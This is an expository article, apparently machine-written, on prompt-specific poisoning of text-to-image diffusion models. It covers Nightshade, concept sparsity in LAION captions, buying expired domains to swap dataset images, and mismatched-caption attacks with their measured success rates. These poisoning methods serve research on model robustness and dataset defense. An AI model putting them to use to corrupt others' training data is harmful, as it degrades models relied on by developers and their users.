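# Concept sparsity and prompt-specific poisoning of text-to-image diffusion models

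## How text-to-image models learn from captions, and how training data is poisoned

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images, most of which automatic scrapers collect from the web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading samples in the training set so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Prompt-specific poisoning targets a single concept, which is a word or short phrase in a prompt that names an object or style, such as "dog" or "cubism". A model with poisoned "dog" data might draw a cat whenever a prompt mentions a dog, but still draw most other things normally.

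Much of the evidence on this attack comes from *Nightshade*, by Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) at the University of Chicago. In their running example, "dog" is the poisoned concept, whose images the attacker wants to corrupt, and "cat" is the destination concept, which the poisoned model draws instead. Although the method is an attack from a model developer's point of view, the group released it as a desktop program for artists who want to deter companies from scraping their work without permission, and counted 250,000 downloads in five days.

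### How a caption steers the drawing

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion and, by 2023, nearly every other leading image generator. Models of this design train on compressed pictures. An image encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a picture $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. In the paper's text-to-image model, each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32. A matching decoder turns the grid back into a picture with little visible loss. Compression saves computation, but it also gives an attacker a target, because the rest of the model receives only the latent of each training image.

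The training program then spoils the latent with random noise $\epsilon$. It picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$. A low $t$ leaves the latent nearly intact, while a high $t$ buries it. A neural network receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and an encoded version of the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the following loss as small as possible:

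$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder that turns it into vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the actual noise and the estimate, averaged over captioned images, noise samples and steps. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, repeatedly estimates the noise using the prompt as the caption and removes a little of it, then decodes the result.

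This loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true. At low noise, the network can do well without the caption because the picture is still visible. At high noise, almost nothing of the picture remains, so the caption is the main clue to what it shows. Suppose a training picture shows a cat but its caption is "a dog in the snow". The loss falls if the network, given "dog", estimates the noise whose removal would leave a cat. Training on this pair shifts the parameters slightly toward drawing cats for "dog", and training on each correctly captioned picture of a dog shifts them back toward drawing dogs.

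An idealized case makes the contest more exact. With a squared error, the best possible estimate is the average of the right answers over all training pairs that fit the input. If a share $q$ of the pairs with a given dog caption actually show cats, then at high noise the best estimate is roughly

$$\epsilon^* \approx (1-q)\,\epsilon_{\text{dog}} + q\,\epsilon_{\text{cat}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average right answers for pictures of dogs and of cats. A network that fitted its data perfectly would draw cats for that caption in about a share $q$ of cases. Real networks do not fit perfectly, and they carry over what they learn from one caption to similar ones, so $q$ is no forecast, and the damage in experiments can run well above it. The idealization is still useful for telling two quantities apart. The poison fraction is the share of poison in the whole training set. The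 per-concept share is the share of poison among the samples about one concept, and it is the per-concept share that stands in the formula.

The caption enters the network through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each location in the latent grid produces a vector, its query. Each word of the caption (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word) produces two vectors, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the network computes

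$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores every location against every word, and a scaling factor based on $d$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores at each location into weights that add up to one, and the location receives a weighted average of the words' values. The review *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between the caption and the regions of the image. Researchers can plot a single word's weights as a map over the picture. In *A-STAR* (2023), the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "bird" highlights the bird.

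Such maps also show how poison changes a model. Shan and colleagues plotted them for Stable Diffusion 2 before and after training on 200 poison samples. The map for "hat" traced a hat in the clean model and a banana, the destination concept, in the poisoned one. In a second case, the map for "handbag" took the shape of a fork after poisoning. Two examples illustrate the effect more than they measure it, but they fit the account above, in which poison changes the shapes the network associates with a word.

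### Where the captions come from

Most of the captions began as alt text, a short description in a web page's code that appears when an image fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built an open collection of image-text pairs on a scale that commercial developers had kept private. They took images with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then removed pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with some large, redundant or possibly malicious files.

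The main filter then used CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training pulls each picture and its own caption together in that space and pushes pictures and other captions apart, so their cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) indicates how well a text fits an image. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of this collection and uses the text half of CLIP to encode prompts. Researchers also use CLIP to judge whether a generated image shows what the prompt named.

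Although the filter removes nine pairs in ten, it tests only whether text and image roughly agree, and no person looks at the pairs. The captions that survive are often crude. The collection's closest match for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset" is captioned "sun snow dog", and other captions consist of product tags or keywords for search engines. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that nobody designed such cleaning steps as a security measure. For instance, an attacker can evade a check for exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) puts the cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, at about 5.5 billion pairs. It was created because the original contained links to suspected child abuse material, not because of poisoning.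 Some developers have since adopted recaptioning, in which a vision-language model writes new captions to replace the alt text, and this changes the attacker's task.

Developers use these pairs either to train a model from scratch or to continue training a finished one. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and uses the whole dataset. According to Shan and colleagues, the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train, which cost about $600,000. Continued training updates a finished model on new data. Developers made Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 this way, each from an earlier version, and companies such as NovelAI use the same method to adapt public models to their own purposes.

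When a model is trained from scratch, poison samples compete directly with every clean sample of the concept. In continued training, they compete with what the model has already learned, but they may make up a much larger share of the new data. For example, 1,000 poison samples are 1% of an update of 100,000 pairs, the size Shan and colleagues used, but less than 0.0002% of a 600-million-pair dataset.

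### How this attack differs from backdoors and from Glaze

Research on poisoning developed around image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, sort the attacks by their aim. A targeted attack makes the classifier mislabel one particular image. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the classifier err only when a picture contains a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner.

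Prompt-specific poisoning most resembles targeted poisoning, except that its target is every prompt that mentions a concept. A backdoor works only if someone later adds a trigger to the model's input, whereas prompt-specific poisoning takes effect when ordinary users type a word such as "dog". According to Shan and colleagues, earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models also required an attacker with more access, who could alter the denoising steps or the training loss. In practice, that means an insider or someone who distributes a tampered-with model.

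The attack also differs from Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists use against style mimicry. A mimic fine-tunes a public model, which means continuing its training on a very small set of images, here 10 to 20 works by one artist. Glaze makes slight changes to the artist's images before they go online. According to *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a model fine-tuned on the altered images paints in some other style. Both tools rely on most of the mimic's images being protected, and they affect only the mimic's own copy of the model. Prompt-specific poison has to work as a small minority among clean images, and if it works, it changes the base model for all its users.

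Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data, choosing both the image and the text, but has no access to the training code or the finished model. They also assume the attacker has a copy of an openly published text-to-image model, which helps in crafting the images.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has access to an open model, since anyone can download one. The assumption that an attacker can add image-text pairs to the training data is more disputable. Whoever runs a web page controls its images and alt text, but a scraper may not collect them. Shan and colleagues expect that a large portion of posted poison will never enter a training set, and they give this as a reason for making each sample as strong as possible.

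### Getting planted images into a dataset

Buying expired domain names is a surer way to poison a dataset than posting images and waiting for them to be collected. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, publishers of large image datasets generally distribute a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images, and each user downloads the images afresh. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that when a domain name on the list lapses, anyone can buy it and then choose what image each listed address on that domain returns.

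They measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains. In the summer of 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B, were on expired domains. Not all of those domains were for sale, but $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, was released, buyers could already have taken over 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because the scraping had lasted nearly a year and some domains scraped early on had since expired.

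An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year. They answered each request with a "not found" error to avoid poisoning anyone's data. By a deliberately strict count, at least ten users a month were downloading LAION-400M.

The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can still poison a specific prompt. For example, an attacker can search the list for entries whose captions mention a dog and serve pictures of cats from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues tested a similar attack on a CLIP-style model. They chose entries with suitable captions on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained the model on the result. The model then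 gave a chosen image the label they wanted 60% of the time.

The method affects only people who download the data after the purchase, and it works only on datasets that circulate as public lists. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion XL on an internal dataset, which an outsider cannot search for expired domains. A straightforward defense is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted integrity checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, but three large collections that appeared after the paper's first version came without hashes.

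One reason for reluctance may be that harmless images would be lost, since websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures. Within months of LAION-400M's release, some 175 million of its images had changed noticeably, and a search of a sample of the domains hosting them found nothing malicious. The search also found no sign that anyone had used the attack for real. The work therefore shows that planting images is cheap but doesn't settle whether anyone does it.

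### Why small amounts of poison seemed harmless

Before 2023, the common view was that large image generators were too big to poison. This view was based on figures that came mostly from classifiers. Shan and colleagues report that, in earlier work, a backdoor attack required poisoning more than 5% of the training set and an indiscriminate attack more than 20%. They also mention a backdoor attack on a diffusion model that poisoned half of the data. In a dataset of 600 million pairs, even 1% would be six million images.

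Experiments suggest that classifiers are hard to damage. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and still got more than 90% accuracy with 100 randomly labeled examples added for each clean one. Lu and colleagues tried deliberate attacks. Adding as many wrongly labeled digits as clean ones lowered the accuracy of two neural networks by about a tenth of a percentage point. Their own optimized poison, at 3% of the clean data, lowered one network's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.0% on MNIST and another's from 95.0% to 89.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

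The same team later offered a theoretical reason in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They studied how much poison it takes to make training settle on a particular set of bad parameters $w$. Training settles where the pulls of all the samples on the parameters (their gradients) cancel out. For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, a single poison sample can pull in the relevant direction with a strength of at most about 0.28, however the attacker designs it. If the clean data pull the other way with average strength $G$, producing $w$ requires a ratio of poison to clean samples of at least $G/0.28$.

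These results are sound, but they concern attacks with different goals. The theorem assumes an attacker who wants one exact set of parameters, and the experiments test attackers who want a classifier to fail on everything. Classifiers and image generators also use what they learn differently. A classifier outputs only its most probable label, so a minority of bad samples may not change the result. An image generator samples from the whole range of pictures that fit a caption, so in the idealized case above, even a minority of cats among the dogs will show up in the output.

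Evidence from 2021 already suggested that attacks with narrower aims need far less poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP-style models trained on three million captioned images. Planting three image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, made the model give one chosen image a chosen label in 40% of trials. Planting 300 pairs installed a backdoor that worked about half the time. The poisoned models did no worse than clean ones on other images. These figures do not carry over directly to image generators, because making a model mislabel one image is a much smaller change than altering how it draws every dog.

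Shan and colleagues objected that the old percentages were shares of the whole training set, when the samples that counteract an attack on "dog" are mainly those about dogs and closely related things. The distinction hardly matters in a ten-digit dataset like MNIST, where each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, but it matters a great deal in a web-scale image collection, where "dog" accounts for only about 0.1% of the pairs. A fifth of a 600-million-pair dataset is 120 million images, while a fifth of its dog pairs is 120,000. That is still a lot of images for one person to plant, but at the prices above it is no longer out of the question.

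## How few training images show any one concept

Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" to mean that only a small number of a training set's images belong to any one concept, however large the set is. How small that number is depends on what one counts. Word frequency is the share of captions that contain the concept's word. Semantic frequency is the share that contain the word or a closely related one, so a caption about a puppy counts toward "dog". Neither equals the share of images that show the concept, because captions omit much of what is visible and sometimes name things that are not in the picture.

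For a dataset of $N$ pairs, the two frequencies of a concept $c$ are

$$w(c) = \frac{\text{captions containing } c}{N}, \qquad s(c) = \frac{\text{captions containing any } c' \text{ with } d(c,c') < 4.8}{N}$$

where $d(c,c')$ measures how far apart two words are in meaning. A word is at distance zero from itself, so semantic frequency is never lower than word frequency.

### Word counts in LAION-Aesthetic

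Shan and colleagues measured both frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with about 600 million image-caption pairs that developers of open models often use. Its captions contain 22,833 different English words that are listed in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers treated every noun as a concept. More than 92% of these concepts each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total.

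Many dictionary nouns rarely appear in image prompts, so for a more practical sample, Shan and colleagues chose ten of the words used most often in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The average word frequency was still only 0.07%. The counts in the table below are the published percentages multiplied by 600 million.

| Concept | Word frequency | Captions with the word | Semantic frequency | Captions with the word or a related one |
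|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 1.69% | 10,100,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% | 19,700,000 |
| face | 0.13% | 780,000 | 0.85% | 5,100,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 192,000 | 0.98% | 5,900,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 | 0.93% | 5,600,000 |
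| palette | 0.018% | 108,000 | 0.38% | 2,300,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

To find related words, Shan and colleagues ran each concept through CLIP's text encoder, which turns a word into a vector. They counted two words as related if the straight-line distance between their vectors was below 4.8, a cutoff they chose after measuring the distances between known synonyms. More than 92% of concepts had a semantic frequency below 0.2%, or 1.2 million pairs. The highest was 4.17%, or about 25 million pairs.

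Semantic frequency, which also counts captions with related words, is 1.4 times the word frequency for "alien" and almost 40 times for "neon". "Sculpture" and "anime" appear in similar numbers of captions, but about 27 times as many captions are related to "sculpture" as to "anime". Related captions matter to an attacker because clean pictures of related things also help the model draw the concept correctly. In a test on 15 objects, semantic frequency tracked the success of attacks more closely than word frequency did.

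### Thousands of images, or hundreds of thousands?

In Shan and colleagues' table of ten words from LAION-Aesthetic captions, the rarest, "alien", appears in about 52,000 captions, "dog" in about 600,000 and "night" in more than a million. These counts are well above the figure in their abstract, where they put the number of training samples per concept "on the order of thousands".

Few training images show any one concept in the smaller dataset that Shan and colleagues used. They trained one model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, and the 121 concepts they attacked had an average of 2,260 related samples each. For the large pretrained models that they attacked through continued training, they put the average at 986,000. The second average is more than 400 times the first, although the two are similar shares of their datasets (0.16% of 600 million and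 0.23% of one million). Each concept has a small share of either dataset, but an attacker has to plant a certain number of images rather than a percentage.

An independent count also suggests that "thousands" is too low for ordinary words. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) lists 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller dataset than LAION-Aesthetic. A count of thousands or fewer is realistic for more specialized concepts, such as individual bird species or aircraft models.

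### What the pictures show

A caption may contain a word even though the picture lacks the thing.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took several hundred images from web-scale collections for each of 20 everyday words and asked three people per image whether the named thing was visible. Of 526 images with "kitchen" in the caption, 172 showed a kitchen, and of 585 with "bedroom", 152 showed a bedroom. The rates were higher for "house" (334 of 651), "car" (370 of 634) and "apartment" (507 of 577). They deliberately spread each sample across world regions and income levels, so these are not estimates for a whole dataset. Still, counting captions that contain "kitchen" could plausibly overstate the number of images that show one by a factor of two or three.

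Captions also name people and art styles that the images don't show. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that only about 60% of the images whose captions name a person or style contain it.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader check in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They searched captions for 4,029 concepts and used an image-tagging model to look for the same concepts in the pictures. In a version of LAION-Aesthetic with about 161 million pairs, the caption and picture had none of these concepts in common in 14% of pairs. The figure for LAION-400M was 5%, and a hand check of 200 pairs gave 7%. The test is lenient, because a caption passes if it gets one concept right, even if it also names something absent.

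Ambiguous words inflate the counts further. Udandarao and colleagues note that many of the most frequent concepts have several meanings, such as "watch", "bear", "fly" and "park". In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Parashar, Lin and colleagues point out that "tiger" also appears in captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. They used one language model to list synonyms for each concept and another to discard captions that used the word in a different sense. They adjusted the definitions they gave the second model until, in a small validation sample, more than 85% of the captions it kept were relevant.

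Other errors make a concept look rarer than it is. Verma and colleagues counted 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that spelling and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". Captions also leave out what is plainly visible. The same team found Abraham Lincoln's face in 52 of 100,000 random images from LAION's English collection, but only one of those 52 captions named him. They expect captions to omit ordinary things, such as shoes or trees, even more often. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that its own LAION-400M rates measure how often captions mention a concept, not how often they describe it when it is visible.

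These errors don't simply cancel out for poisoning. A model learns what "dog" means from pictures captioned with the word, so a picture of a dog whose caption never mentions it does little to counteract cats labeled as dogs, and neither does a dog-food coupon with "dog" in its caption. Only clean pairs in which the caption names a dog and the picture shows one directly counteract an attack on "dog," and there are fewer of them than the word count suggests. Recaptioning could change this by naming the dogs that alt text left out.

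### The long tail in other collections

Udandarao and colleagues counted a concept only if it appeared in both the caption and the picture. Concept frequencies had a long tail in every dataset they examined. A few concepts were very common, while more than two thirds had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset. The datasets ranged from three million to 400 million pairs and were gathered and cleaned in different ways, yet the correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. This is probably because the datasets were scraped from the web, where concept frequencies also have a long tail.

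At the bottom of this distribution, "order of thousands" becomes accurate, or even an overestimate. Udandarao and colleagues assembled a test set of 290 rare concepts, including the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog. These concepts averaged about 1,100 matching pairs each, with a median below 100.

Many concepts remain rare even when developers deliberately balance the training data. Parashar and colleagues looked at MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model whose developers collected images for 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 per phrase. The average phrase still had only about 1,200 images, and more than half had fewer than 50, because capping common concepts does not add images of concepts that are rare on the web.

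Developers of newer models describe the same problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that web-scale image-text data concentrate on common material such as generic portraits, causing "severe long-tail distributions". Its developers rebalanced their data and ended up with about 300 million pairs. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which the developers trained small add-on models on a few examples of rare concepts and styles, used them to generate more images, and mixed a small proportion of these into later training. Such steps raise the number of clean images for selected rare concepts, but they may also leave common concepts with fewer clean images than an unfiltered scrape would.

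Narrower descriptions are rarer still. In Re-LAION's English collection, Basu and colleagues found that 77% of the captions that mention a place referred to just 15 countries. Even a concept as common as "house" therefore has very few examples from most of the world. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds a similar scarcity in LAION-2B captions that give a number of objects or say where one object is in relation to another.

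### How well models draw rare concepts

If models could fill the gaps in their training data from everything else they had seen, sparsity would matter less. The evidence suggests that they do so only in part. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequency with performance in 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators and found a relationship that was roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

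where $f(c)$ is the number of matching training pairs and $a$ and $b$ vary from model to model. Each tenfold increase in the number of pairs adds about the same amount to the score. For example, among the CLIP models they tested, the largest one with LAION-400M as its training data averaged 62% accuracy on concepts with 10 to 100 matching pairs, 68% with 100 to 1,000, and 77% with 1,000 to 10,000.

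That model also scored 60% on concepts with no matching pairs. The counting method misses some images, so all of these counts are approximate, and the model may have seen a concept even when its count is zero.

The pattern is less clear for image generators. Automatic scores for attractiveness and fit to the prompt rose with frequency, but human ratings from an existing benchmark were inconsistent. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran their own small study. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate headshots of 360 public figures, and six volunteers compared these with reference photographs. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of captions that named the person.

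In another test, they used generated pictures of rare and frequent concepts to search a gallery of real photographs. The closest match was correct 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts, depending on the generator. Parashar and colleagues give a single example, in which DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL both failed to draw a night snake, one of the rarest animals in their count.

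*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator that drew a bank when prompted for "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling. With "Ghana" added to the prompt, it drew a man. The picture resembled the dish only when the prompt also said that banku is a kind of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater would still have seen a generic dumpling. The model seems to have relied first on a more common word with a similar spelling, and then on the country.

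Evidence for the link comes from the images themselves as well as from caption counts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured frequency with a network that breaks pictures down into recurring visual features. Across four generators, common features tended to appear in generated pictures about as often as they should, while rare ones showed larger errors.

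All of this evidence is correlational, and rare concepts differ from common ones in other ways. Many of the rarest are species or aircraft that even a person would struggle to tell apart. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that frequent concepts do better because the training set contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and the relationship held for a CLIP model trained on the rest, as it did for CLIP models trained entirely on synthetic images. Neither experiment changed the data for one concept while leaving the other concepts' data unchanged.

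### From sparsity to vulnerability

Shan and colleagues argue that sparsity makes poisoning feasible. Their argument rests on several premises, and frequency counts establish only the first, that each concept appears in a small share of the training set. This is true of LAION-Aesthetic and every other web collection described above.

The argument also assumes that what a model draws for "dog" depends mainly on pictures of dogs and related things, not on the hundreds of millions of other images. The poor results for rare concepts support this assumption, since the rest of the dataset evidently did not make up for the missing pictures. The training loss also supports it, because training on a caption about dogs mostly affects what the model draws for similar captions. A poisoning experiment tests the assumption directly by adding bad data for one concept and checking whether that concept alone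 changes.

Prompt-specific poisoning also requires that a few hundred images be enough to teach a model an association. Verma and colleagues provide relevant evidence from a study of copyright and privacy. They took four sets of 400 people or art styles, ranked the members of each set by how many training images showed them, and looked for the point at which generated pictures began to resemble the real ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, that point was 112 images for classical art styles, 198 for modern ones, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it ranged from 185 to 527. The earlier models drew on a collection of 2.3 billion image-text pairs, so even 364 images made up less than 0.00002% of it.

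Verma and colleagues estimated these thresholds from finished models. They did not retrain a model with more or fewer images of the same person, which would have cost far too much. Still, the estimates suggest that a few hundred images can affect a model trained on billions.

However, it is easier for a model to learn a new name than to change the meaning of a familiar one. Few other images compete for a minor politician's name, whereas hundreds of thousands are already associated with "dog". The attacks work only if a small number of poison samples can outweigh a much larger number of clean ones, which frequency counts cannot establish. If each poison sample canceled out one clean sample, an attacker would need about 52,000 to match the captions that contain "alien" and 600,000 for "dog", before counting related words. Sparsity reduces the number of poison samples needed from the tens of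 millions implied by older poisoning percentages, but it does not explain how the reported attacks succeeded with only a few hundred or thousand.

Part of the difference could come from the uneven quality of clean data. Many captions name things that are not in the picture, and many pictures are cluttered. Verma and colleagues found 706 images of the celebrity Cacee Cobb, well above their threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model drew her badly. An attacker can avoid these problems by choosing clear pictures of a single destination concept and captions that always name the poisoned concept. Experiments are needed to determine how many clean samples have the same effect as one poison sample.

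The rest could come from continued training, because a small update contains few clean pictures of any one concept. If a developer updated a model with 100,000 random pairs in which words were as frequent as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 captions would contain "dog" and about nine would contain "alien". Adding 1,000 poison samples for "dog" would then make them 91% of the "dog" captions in the update. In a 600-million-pair dataset for training from scratch, 1,000 poison samples would make up 0.17% of the captions for "dog" and 1.9% for "alien". The model trained on a million pairs falls in between, with 500 poison samples making up about 18% of the data related to an average concept.

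## Poisoning with mismatched captions

The simplest way to exploit a sparse concept is to attach false captions to ordinary pictures. To make a model draw cats for "dog", an attacker pairs captions that mention dogs with clear pictures of cats. Each pair is a sample of mismatched-caption poison, also called dirty-label poison. The attacker needs no special software or knowledge of the model, and the same pairs can go into the training data of any image generator.

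Varied captions help the attack. If every cat picture had the caption "a dog in the snow", the network might associate cats with snow or with that one sentence. If the captions instead describe dogs on beaches, dogs on sofas and dogs wearing leashes, the only thing the captions share is the word "dog", and the only thing the pictures share is a cat. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) used generated images instead of photographs. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "a photo of" the destination concept and paired each result with a real LAION-Aesthetics caption about the poisoned concept.

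### Why every picture should show the same wrong thing

An attacker could also pair the dog captions with random pictures, such as a bridge, a cake and a violin. This would do as much damage as using only cats in the idealized case from the first section, where the network fits its data perfectly, because the share of wrong pictures would be the same. But a real network learns from a limited number of samples, which makes it more effective to use wrong pictures that all show the same subject.

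A simplified calculation shows why. Each poison sample pulls the parameters in some direction. Suppose that this pull has a part of size $m$ that all $n$ samples share and a part of typical size $r$ that differs independently from sample to sample. The size of the total pull is then roughly

$$\sqrt{n^2m^2 + n\,r^2}$$

The shared part grows in proportion to $n$, while the differing parts partly cancel and grow only with $\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 samples, the shared part grows by a factor of 1,000 and the differing parts by a factor of about 32. When all the pictures show cats, the shared part includes both the pull away from dogs and the pull toward cats. Random pictures share little except the pull away from dogs, so the network has no clear replacement to learn.

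The digit classifiers that withstood 100 randomly labeled examples per clean one illustrate the same point. If 100 random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets ten, and the clean label puts the correct digit ahead by 11 to 10. If all 100 had carried the same wrong label, that label would have won by 100 to 1. Ding and colleagues observed a related effect in attacks on many concepts at once. When they picked each concept's destination at random, the resulting changes pointed in uncoordinated directions and could amplify or cancel one another.

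### The main experiments

Shan and colleagues tested mismatched captions on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). They trained latent diffusion models from scratch on one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, with the poison mixed in. They also continued training three pretrained models on new pairs from LAION. These models were Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, which removes noise directly from small images instead of from latents.

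The attack success rate was measured separately with a CLIP-based classifier and with human raters. The classifier assigned each generated picture to a concept, and the attack counted as a success if it chose any concept other than the poisoned one. The raters judged whether the picture matched the prompt. When an attack is meant to turn dogs into cats, neither measure requires a cat to appear, so an unrecognizable animal may also count as a success.

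For the models trained from scratch, 500 poison samples gave a success rate of 77% according to CLIP and 82% according to the raters. With 1,000 samples, the rates rose to 92% and 98%. The raters' figures may be higher because a classifier has to choose some concept, and a badly drawn dog can still be closer to "dog" than to anything else on its list.

These results help estimate how many clean samples one poison sample can outweigh. If each poison sample counted the same as a clean one, the failure rate under the idealized formula would equal the poison's share of the data about an average concept, which was 18% with 500 poison samples and 31% with 1,000. To match the CLIP results, each poison sample must count for about 15 clean ones with 500 poison samples and about 26 with 1,000.

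Those ratios probably overstate the strength of the poison, because many clean samples related to a concept don't directly oppose an attack on it. Small models also fail without poison. When Ding and colleagues trained a clean model from scratch on 150,000 pairs, 24% of its pictures fell below their CLIP threshold for matching the prompt. But a failure rate of that size still wouldn't explain most of the damage.

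The attack needed only slightly more poison against the finished models, although Shan and colleagues had expected them to be harder to poison because they had already learned each concept from far more samples. With 750 poison samples, about 85% of the pictures were wrong, and with 1,000 the rate passed 90%. Both amounts are several times the roughly 160 clean samples related to an average concept that a random update of 100,000 pairs would contain.

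### Newer models and different doses

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), at the same university, later tested mismatched captions on other models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. They poisoned 25 concepts at once with 125 samples each and continued training three models. One was FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter model that uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net design. A CLIP classifier then sorted ten pictures per concept into 100 possible concepts.

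Ding and colleagues used two datasets built for classifiers, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, whose classes include individual dog breeds, they trained a clean model on all 1.2 million images, then updated it with 5,000 pairs covering 100 classes. Each poisoned class had 50 mismatched pairs in the update and no correct ones. For CIFAR-10, they trained from scratch and gave each poisoned class 3,000 mismatched pairs alongside its 5,000 correct ones.

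| Experiment | Training | Poison samples per concept | Poison fraction | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | from scratch | 500 | 0.05% | 77% |
| Shan and colleagues | from scratch | 1,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
| Shan and colleagues | continued, three models | 750 | 0.75% | about 85% |
| Shan and colleagues | continued, three models | 1,000 | 1% | over 90% |
| Wu and colleagues | continued, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 125 | 25% | 85% |
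| Wu and colleagues | continued, SDXL | 125 | 25% | 93% |
| Wu and colleagues | continued, FLUX | 125 | 25% | 100% |
| Ding and colleagues, ImageNet | continued, 10 classes poisoned | 50 | 10% | 99% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | from scratch, 2 classes poisoned | 3,000 | 11% | 20% |

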